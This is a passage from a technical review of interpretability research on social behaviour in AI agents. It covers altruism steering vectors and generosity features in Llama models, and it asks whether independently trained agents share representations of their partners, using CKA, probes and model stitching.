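Steering against altruism worked poorly, and beyond a strength of −2 it increased offers in two games. If the model represented concern for others on a single scale, steering down that scale should have worked about as well as steering up, at least until giving reached zero. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions.

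#### One's own altruism and other people's

Sun and Zhang also built a vector for *expecting* altruism from others by changing the instructions so that the paired answers expressed optimism or pessimism about how people behave. When they asked the model to predict how much the other player would give it, the expectation vector moved the predictions more than the vector for the model's own altruism did, and more consistently in the intended direction. The same held for forgiveness.

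This distinction matters for social dilemmas, where a player may cooperate because it cares about its partner or because it expects its partner to cooperate. Partly separate vectors suggest that a language model could represent these two reasons separately. Full separation would also require the expectation vector to have less effect than the altruism vector on the model's own giving, which the comparison does not cover. One set of answers contains advice on what to do and the other contains predictions about people, so some of the distance between the vectors may reflect the kind of text.

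### Sparse features for generosity

Zhang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the hidden state into smaller parts. The autoencoders of Koul and colleagues squeeze a hidden state through a narrow layer. A sparse autoencoder instead has a very wide middle layer in which only a few units are active at a time. It rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum,

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps nearly all the fᵢ at zero. Because so few features are active at once, a single feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a kind of word. Nothing guarantees this, however, and researchers have to check what each feature responds to and what it does.

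The experiment had four steps.

1. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs of Dictator Game prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish". The difference between the two hidden states is δ.
2. They scored each feature by δ·dᵢ, which measures how far the difference lies along that feature. They kept features whose score was large and had the same sign in all nine versions of the pair, with different sums of money, synonyms and phrasing.
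3. From roughly eight million features across 32 layers, they selected the top 2,048.
4. They swapped the values of these features between the two prompts, and later added them as a steering vector to a neutral prompt.

The model gave 46.4% of the money with a neutral prompt, 49.1% as a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% as a "selfish" one. Nearly all the contrast therefore comes from the word "selfish", so the features may reflect that word's effect on the model more than generosity.

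Swapping the features shifted giving in the expected directions. The largest effects came from features that were more active on reasoning problems than on simple judgements such as classifying the mood of a sentence. Under the "generous" prompt, setting these features to their "selfish" values lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for the same number of features drawn at random from the rest of the selection.

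The steering vector also worked in games that were not used to find it. In the Trust Game, an investor sends money that triples on the way, and the recipient may return some of it. With a neutral prompt, the model invested 16.4% of its money. Adding the vector raised this to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered it to 2.8%. Adding the vector also raised contributions in the Public Goods Game, a social dilemma in which each of four players receives 50 cents for every dollar anyone contributes. Contributing a dollar therefore costs the contributor 50 cents and gives the other three players $1.50 in total.

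Such transfer shows that the effect doesn't depend on the particular wording of the Dictator Game, but a simpler mechanism than concern for others could still explain it. Every answer in these games is a number, and a higher number usually means more for someone else. Zhang and colleagues looked at which words each feature makes more likely. Among the features they could connect with a strategy, about two-thirds promoted words such as "zero" and "minimal", and the rest promoted words such as "split", "equal" and "50". A vector made of such features could raise the answer in every game just by making low numbers less likely and middle ones more likely.

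One way to tell these explanations apart is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide $100 and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. A responder who cares about the proposer should accept smaller offers, since rejecting one leaves the proposer with nothing. The steering vector instead raised the smallest offer that the model would accept. This is the opposite of what we would expect from altruism, but it is consistent with both a preference for equal shares and a bias towards higher numbers.

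As a control, the researchers applied the vector while the model solved three arithmetic puzzles. The answers hardly changed, so the vector does not distort every number the model produces. But each puzzle has one right answer, and none involves dividing anything. A better control would ask the model to divide $100 between two of its own accounts. If the vector moved that answer towards $50 as well, its effect would have little to do with other people. Zhang and colleagues also applied the vector when the model divided money between a safe and a risky asset, but the main text doesn't give the results.

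They also varied whether the recipient got 25 cents or four dollars for each dollar given. Adding the vector increased giving in both versions. If steering made the model value the recipient's welfare, it should increase giving more in the four-dollar version. If it only made the model more likely to answer "50", giving would rise to about the same level in both.

### A test for reciprocity in a prompt

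None of the four studies tested whether a language model's record of how its partner has treated it affects what it does. The larger models' switch to defection against Llama-3-8B most needs explaining. It is easier to study in a language model than it would be in a recurrent agent, because an experimenter can edit the history of earlier rounds in the prompt.

One simple design uses two histories that contain exactly the same words. Both begin with several rounds of mutual cooperation. In the last round of the first history, the model cooperates and its partner defects, while in the second their moves are swapped. Tit-for-tat defects after the first history and cooperates after the second. A probe that only counts how often each move appears cannot distinguish the two histories.

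If each line gives the model's move first and the partner's second, a model that simply repeats the last move it read will still look like a tit-for-tat player. This is a real risk because, with neutral labels, the final probabilities in Llama-3-8B mostly followed whichever move the history repeated. Half of the prompts should therefore give the partner's move first. The moves should also have neutral names so that the word "Cooperate" doesn't influence the model's choice.

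If the model still retaliates, the researcher can copy the part of the hidden state that carries the partner's move from one history to the other. The choice of layer matters because the original line remains in the prompt, and later layers can recover the true move from it, much as the agent in the corridor experiment may have corrected a false estimate when it saw its partner again. Replacing the hidden states at the words of that line, as well as at the end of the prompt, would prevent this. If the swap fails only when the hidden states at that line are left unchanged, that would suggest that the model retrieves its partner's move from the prompt each time it acts and stores no lasting record of it.

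## Whether independently trained agents arrive at the same social variables

A variable that a probe finds in one trained agent may be an accident of that agent's training run. Researchers can check this by training more agents with different architectures and different seeds (the random numbers that set a network's starting weights). If these agents all end up carrying a record of their partner's defections, the variable seems to come from the game they share rather than from any particular network.

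The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a general version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a short summary captures most of what matters about a system from far away, and that many kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same summaries. For a player in the Clean Up orchard, "this co-player cleans a lot" could summarize thousands of movements at the river. Critics reply that current AI systems may agree because they learn from similar human-made data, and that a concept like justice may depend on the history of our species. Agents that learn a game from scratch have no human data in common, but they are usually similar in many other ways.

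### Other reasons for agreement

Twenty runs of the same program with different seeds share a learning rule, a format for observations and any extra training objectives. The extra objective in Agapiou and colleagues' baseline agent, for example, might make the agent in every run retain details of recent events that it doesn't need for the game. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) compares reinforcement learning algorithms and concludes that which pairs of equivalent situations a network represents as similar depends on what the algorithm trains it to do. Researchers would have to vary the algorithm and the extra objectives as well as the seed before attributing shared social variables to the environment.

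Training more agents doesn't remove a confound. If every agent stores only apple density, which correlates with a co-player's reward, the agents have converged on a variable that isn't social, and a probe for the co-player's reward will be equally misleading in all of them.

Sometimes independently trained agents share a variable because the game requires it. An agent that plays tit-for-tat across a delay has to remember something that distinguishes its partner's cooperation from its defection, so ten such agents will all do so, whatever their architecture. A researcher could have worked that out by counting memory states. Agreement is more informative when two variables would serve the agents equally well and they all learn the same one.

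### Measuring agreement

To compare two networks, researchers usually feed both the same recorded situations. Let X hold one network's hidden states, with a row for each situation and a column for each unit, and let Y hold the other's. The researcher first subtracts each column's average. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is then

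CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the two networks place the situations in the same pattern relative to each other, and 0 if no unit in one is correlated with any unit in the other. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts CKA among the most widely used measures.

CKA does not change when the hidden state is rotated or uniformly rescaled, but it does change when single directions are stretched. Kornblith and colleagues chose a measure with this sensitivity because, as they prove, a measure unaffected by every invertible linear change cannot distinguish networks that have at least as many units as there are recorded situations, provided the recorded states are linearly independent. However, CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the hidden state varies most,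 and these may have nothing to do with the partner.

Researchers can look for a single variable in two networks by transferring a probe. They train the probe on the first network, fit a linear map from the second network's hidden states to the first's, and apply the unchanged probe to the mapped states. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes how the quality of such a least-squares fit can also measure similarity. A transferred probe tests only for its target variable, and it doesn't show that either network uses that variable. Testing the map on new episodes helps rule out overfitting.

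Model stitching tests whether one network's later layers can use the output of another network's early layers. The researcher connects the two through a small trained layer and checks whether the combined network still plays well. This test doesn't detect information that the later layers don't need. The trained layer, like a powerful probe, may also compute the needed information itself rather than get it from the early layers.

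Researchers can also ignore geometry and compare the finite-state machines they extract from the networks. A minimised machine depends only on behaviour, so two agents that always act alike must have the same one. Agreement between minimised machines is therefore no evidence, beyond the agents' matching behaviour, that they are internally alike.

### The same behaviour on different geometry

A small example shows how much these measures can disagree. Three networks, each with two hidden units, play against a partner that chooses every move by tossing a coin. In each round, a light shows red or green at random and has no effect on the payoffs. Let m be the partner's last move and ℓ the colour of the light, each written as 1 or −1.

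| Network | Hidden state | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | (m, 0) | Tit-for-tat |
| Busy | (m, 3ℓ) | Tit-for-tat |
| Defector | (0, 3ℓ) | Always defects |

The networks Plain and Busy both reduce to the two-state machine for tit-for-tat, and both store the partner's last move in their first unit.

| Measure | Plain and Busy | Busy and Defector |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy of a transferred probe for the partner's last move | 100% | 50% |
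| Tit-for-tat moves reproduced after stitching | 100% | 50% |
| Minimised machine | Same | Different |

The CKA similarity between Busy and the other tit-for-tat player is only 1/√82, or about 0.11, while the similarity between Busy and Defector, which has no memory of its partner, is close to 1. This happens because the light varies three times as widely as the partner's move in Busy's states, so it dominates the comparison. A linear map from Defector's states to Busy's has the same problem. It explains 90% of the variance but loses the partner's move, which is the only variable that affects what Busy plays.

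Networks with identical hidden states can also behave differently. If a researcher reverses the weights of Plain's action head, the altered network cooperates after a defection and defects after cooperation. Its hidden states don't change, so its CKA with the original is 1, even though the two never make the same move.

### Runs that settle on different strategies

In social dilemmas, separate training runs can settle on different equilibria, an obstacle that is less common in single-agent tasks. For example, some of Weis and colleagues' actor-critic agents fell back into mutual defection while others kept cooperating, depending on the seed.

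Suppose that out of 20 runs, five produce tit-for-tat agents and 15 produce constant defectors. After a delay, a probe recovers the partner's last move 95% of the time from each tit-for-tat agent and 50% of the time from each defector. The average is 61%, but no single agent is close to that figure. The same average could come from 20 agents that all retain a little information about the move.

Researchers therefore have to match agents by behaviour before comparing their hidden states. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) concludes that, in reinforcement learning in general, agreement between seeds can depend on which policies the runs reached. It cites experiments by Shi and colleagues in which agents whose initial weights favoured different actions also developed different internal features.

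Total reward is a poor basis for matching agents, because many different strategies earn the same reward when they cooperate with copies of themselves. It is better to play each agent against a partner that moves at random, estimate how likely the agent is to cooperate after each of the four possible results of a round, and then repeat the test with delays. The agents should also see the same histories, containing only moves that each agent would have made itself, so that no network is responding to a game it would never have played.

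*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) trained the two classifier networks in each pair differently, then gave both the same final phase of training. In 16 of 20 pairs, the networks reached matching accuracy within the first 10,000 updates of that phase. At that point, their internal representations still differed, and they disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions. If two agents in a repeated game disagreed on 3% of moves, those moves could include every response to a rare defection.

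Matching also limits the conclusion to agents that reciprocate. If all five reciprocating agents in the invented example carry a record of the partner, then agents that reciprocate in this game tend to carry one, but the game itself doesn't necessarily produce it, since 15 of the 20 runs ended without one. A study should report the share of reciprocating agents that carry the record and the share of all runs that produce it, counting agents that learned together as a single run.

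### Evidence from recurrent networks trained on memory tasks

The largest comparison of this kind that bears on reciprocity is *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, though none of its tasks is a game. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using 30 seeds for every combination of four recurrent architectures (including the LSTM), two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights.

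In one task, a network received three streams of occasional +1 and −1 pulses and had to report the latest pulse in each. An agent playing tit-for-tat with three separate partners needs the same memory, because it must track whether each partner last cooperated or defected, which gives eight possible combinations.

The researchers compared the networks' geometry mainly with SVCCA, which keeps the directions along which activity varies most and then finds the linear combinations that correlate best between two networks. To compare dynamics, they looked for fixed points, which are hidden states that don't change while no pulse arrives. A representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination, and unstable ones between them that directed its transitions from one memory to another. They turned each network's fixed points into a graph of possible transitions and measured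 the distance between graphs.

The networks' geometry differed systematically with architecture and activation function, and CKA scores grouped the networks similarly. Their transition graphs differed much less. In another task, adding up a noisy signal, untrained networks sometimes resembled trained ones more closely than trained networks with different activation functions resembled each other. A high similarity score can therefore reflect architecture rather than learning.

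These results suggest comparing agents by which of their memory states lead to which others. But they are weak evidence that agents trained in the same environment will settle on the same variable when several would work. The researchers trained the networks to report the stored bits, so every successful network had to keep them, whereas agents that learn from reward might never form the eight memories. The researchers also dropped the fewer than a tenth of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points, which made the remaining graphs look more alike.

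### Two simulators of the same Atari games

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) compares IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models with very different architectures, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. A world model is a network that learns to predict a game's next frames so that an agent can practise on the predictions. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Neither network chooses actions, so the study provides only indirect evidence about what agents represent.

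The best linear probes on each model gave these R² values in Breakout, where a negative value means the probe predicted worse than always guessing the average.

| Variable | IRIS | DIAMOND | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical position | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Paddle position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agreement on paddle position and score means little, because a linear probe can read both directly from the screen. The agreement on the ball is more interesting, because both models made the ball's position far easier for a probe to read than it was in the pixels, and to almost the same degree.

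The two architectures represented the horizontal position in different layers. In IRIS, it was about equally readable at every layer of the transformer. In DIAMOND, a linear probe could not read it in the early layers, read it best at the narrow middle of the network, and read it less well after that. In one later layer, a linear probe had an R² of −0.27 and a nonlinear probe had 0.91. A researcher who had used only a linear probe on that layer would have concluded that IRIS represents the position and DIAMOND does not.

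Zhang fitted separate probes to each model and did not transfer them, so the two models may store the position in quite different formats. The intervention tests covered only IRIS. Larger shifts along a probe's direction changed its predictions more, but that could be true of many directions, and Zhang reports no random directions for comparison. The error ranges come from splitting the recorded frames, not from retraining the models, so they do not measure variation across training seeds. Both models also had to predict the same kind of frames, and neither could draw the ball in the right place without tracking it.

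### Agents and mice that interact

In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity of prefrontal cortex neurons in pairs of mice and of hidden units in pairs of trained agents. They searched for "shared neural dimensions", patterns of activity in one individual that rise and fall together with patterns in the other. This is the best-known report of common representations in social agents, but it does not measure whether independently trained agents arrive at the same social variables.

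The calculation starts from the product XᵀY, which is closely related to the numerator of CKA. Each row here is one moment in an encounter, and each individual has its own view of that moment, whereas in CKA each row is one situation that both networks receive.

The agents played on a 10-by-10 grid. A chaser earned reward for colliding with an explorer, and the explorer earned reward for reaching new squares. Each agent had a separate recurrent network of 256 units and saw only the 7-by-7 area around itself. Zhang and colleagues trained ten pairs from different seeds, along with control pairs that earned nothing for colliding and could not see each other.

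The interacting agents had significantly more shared dimensions than the controls. The control agents had almost none even when they were shown their partner's position after training, so common input alone does not explain the result. When the researchers removed the chaser's ten strongest shared dimensions before it chose its actions, the chaser collided with the explorer less often and kept it in view for less of the time. Removing about the same amount of other variation had no significant effect.

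This is good evidence that the removed activity helps the chaser to chase, but not that separate agents arrive at the same variable. Two partners can have correlated hidden states while representing different things. If the chaser stores the explorer's position and the explorer stores how far it has fled, the two will rise and fall together because one causes the other. The mouse data illustrate the difference, since average neural activity was correlated within interacting pairs but not significantly between mice from different pairs.

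Chasers represented their partner's behaviour more strongly than explorers did, and this held when Zhang and colleagues trained new agents with different reward values. Mice that chased more also represented their partner more strongly. An agent's role may therefore influence how much it represents about others. Similarly, partner modelling in Overcooked depended on whether the agent could direct its partner. However, the game Zhang and colleagues used is a pursuit task rather than a social dilemma, and their measure covers the partner's actions and position but not its reward.

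A companion study, *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, comes closer to comparing learners trained apart. Mice and artificial agents learned similar tasks that required coordination for shared rewards, and the paper describes the agents' representations as "reminiscent" of those in the mouse brain. The senior author, Weizhe Hong, says more strongly in UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* that both systems "independently developed similar behavioral strategies and neural representations". Although mice and recurrent networks differ in architecture, a task that requires coordination gives any successful learner a reason to track its partner, and with a shared reward neither partner gains by defecting. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also study partners that interact in *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting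 Language Models*, which looks for synchrony between language models.

### What nobody has measured

A limited search found no published study that compared the hidden states of independently trained agents in a social dilemma for shared representations of a partner's record, a reputation or a co-player's reward. The Overcooked experiments of Mon-Williams and colleagues also leave the question open, because the researchers kept only the best agent for each kitchen.

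The ordinary prisoner's dilemma would be an informative test of whether independently trained agents arrive at the same variables, because more than one variable would work. An agent that sees both its partner's move and its own payoff can play tit-for-tat by remembering either one, since the payoff always reveals the move during training.

After training, a researcher could make the partner cooperate but set the agent's payoff to 0. Only an agent that relies on its payoff, rather than on the partner's action, would then retaliate. If each run were independently equally likely to settle on either variable, the chance of ten runs all agreeing would be 1 in 512 (2 × ½¹⁰).

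Even if the agents in all ten runs learned the same variable, that would not show why they learned it. The payoff input ranges from 0 to 5 and the partner's move perhaps from 0 to 1, and a network may learn faster from the input with the wider range. To test this, the researcher would have to rescale both inputs to the same range and train again. If the agents then switched to the other variable, the format of their observations, rather than the dilemma, had determined which variable they first learned.
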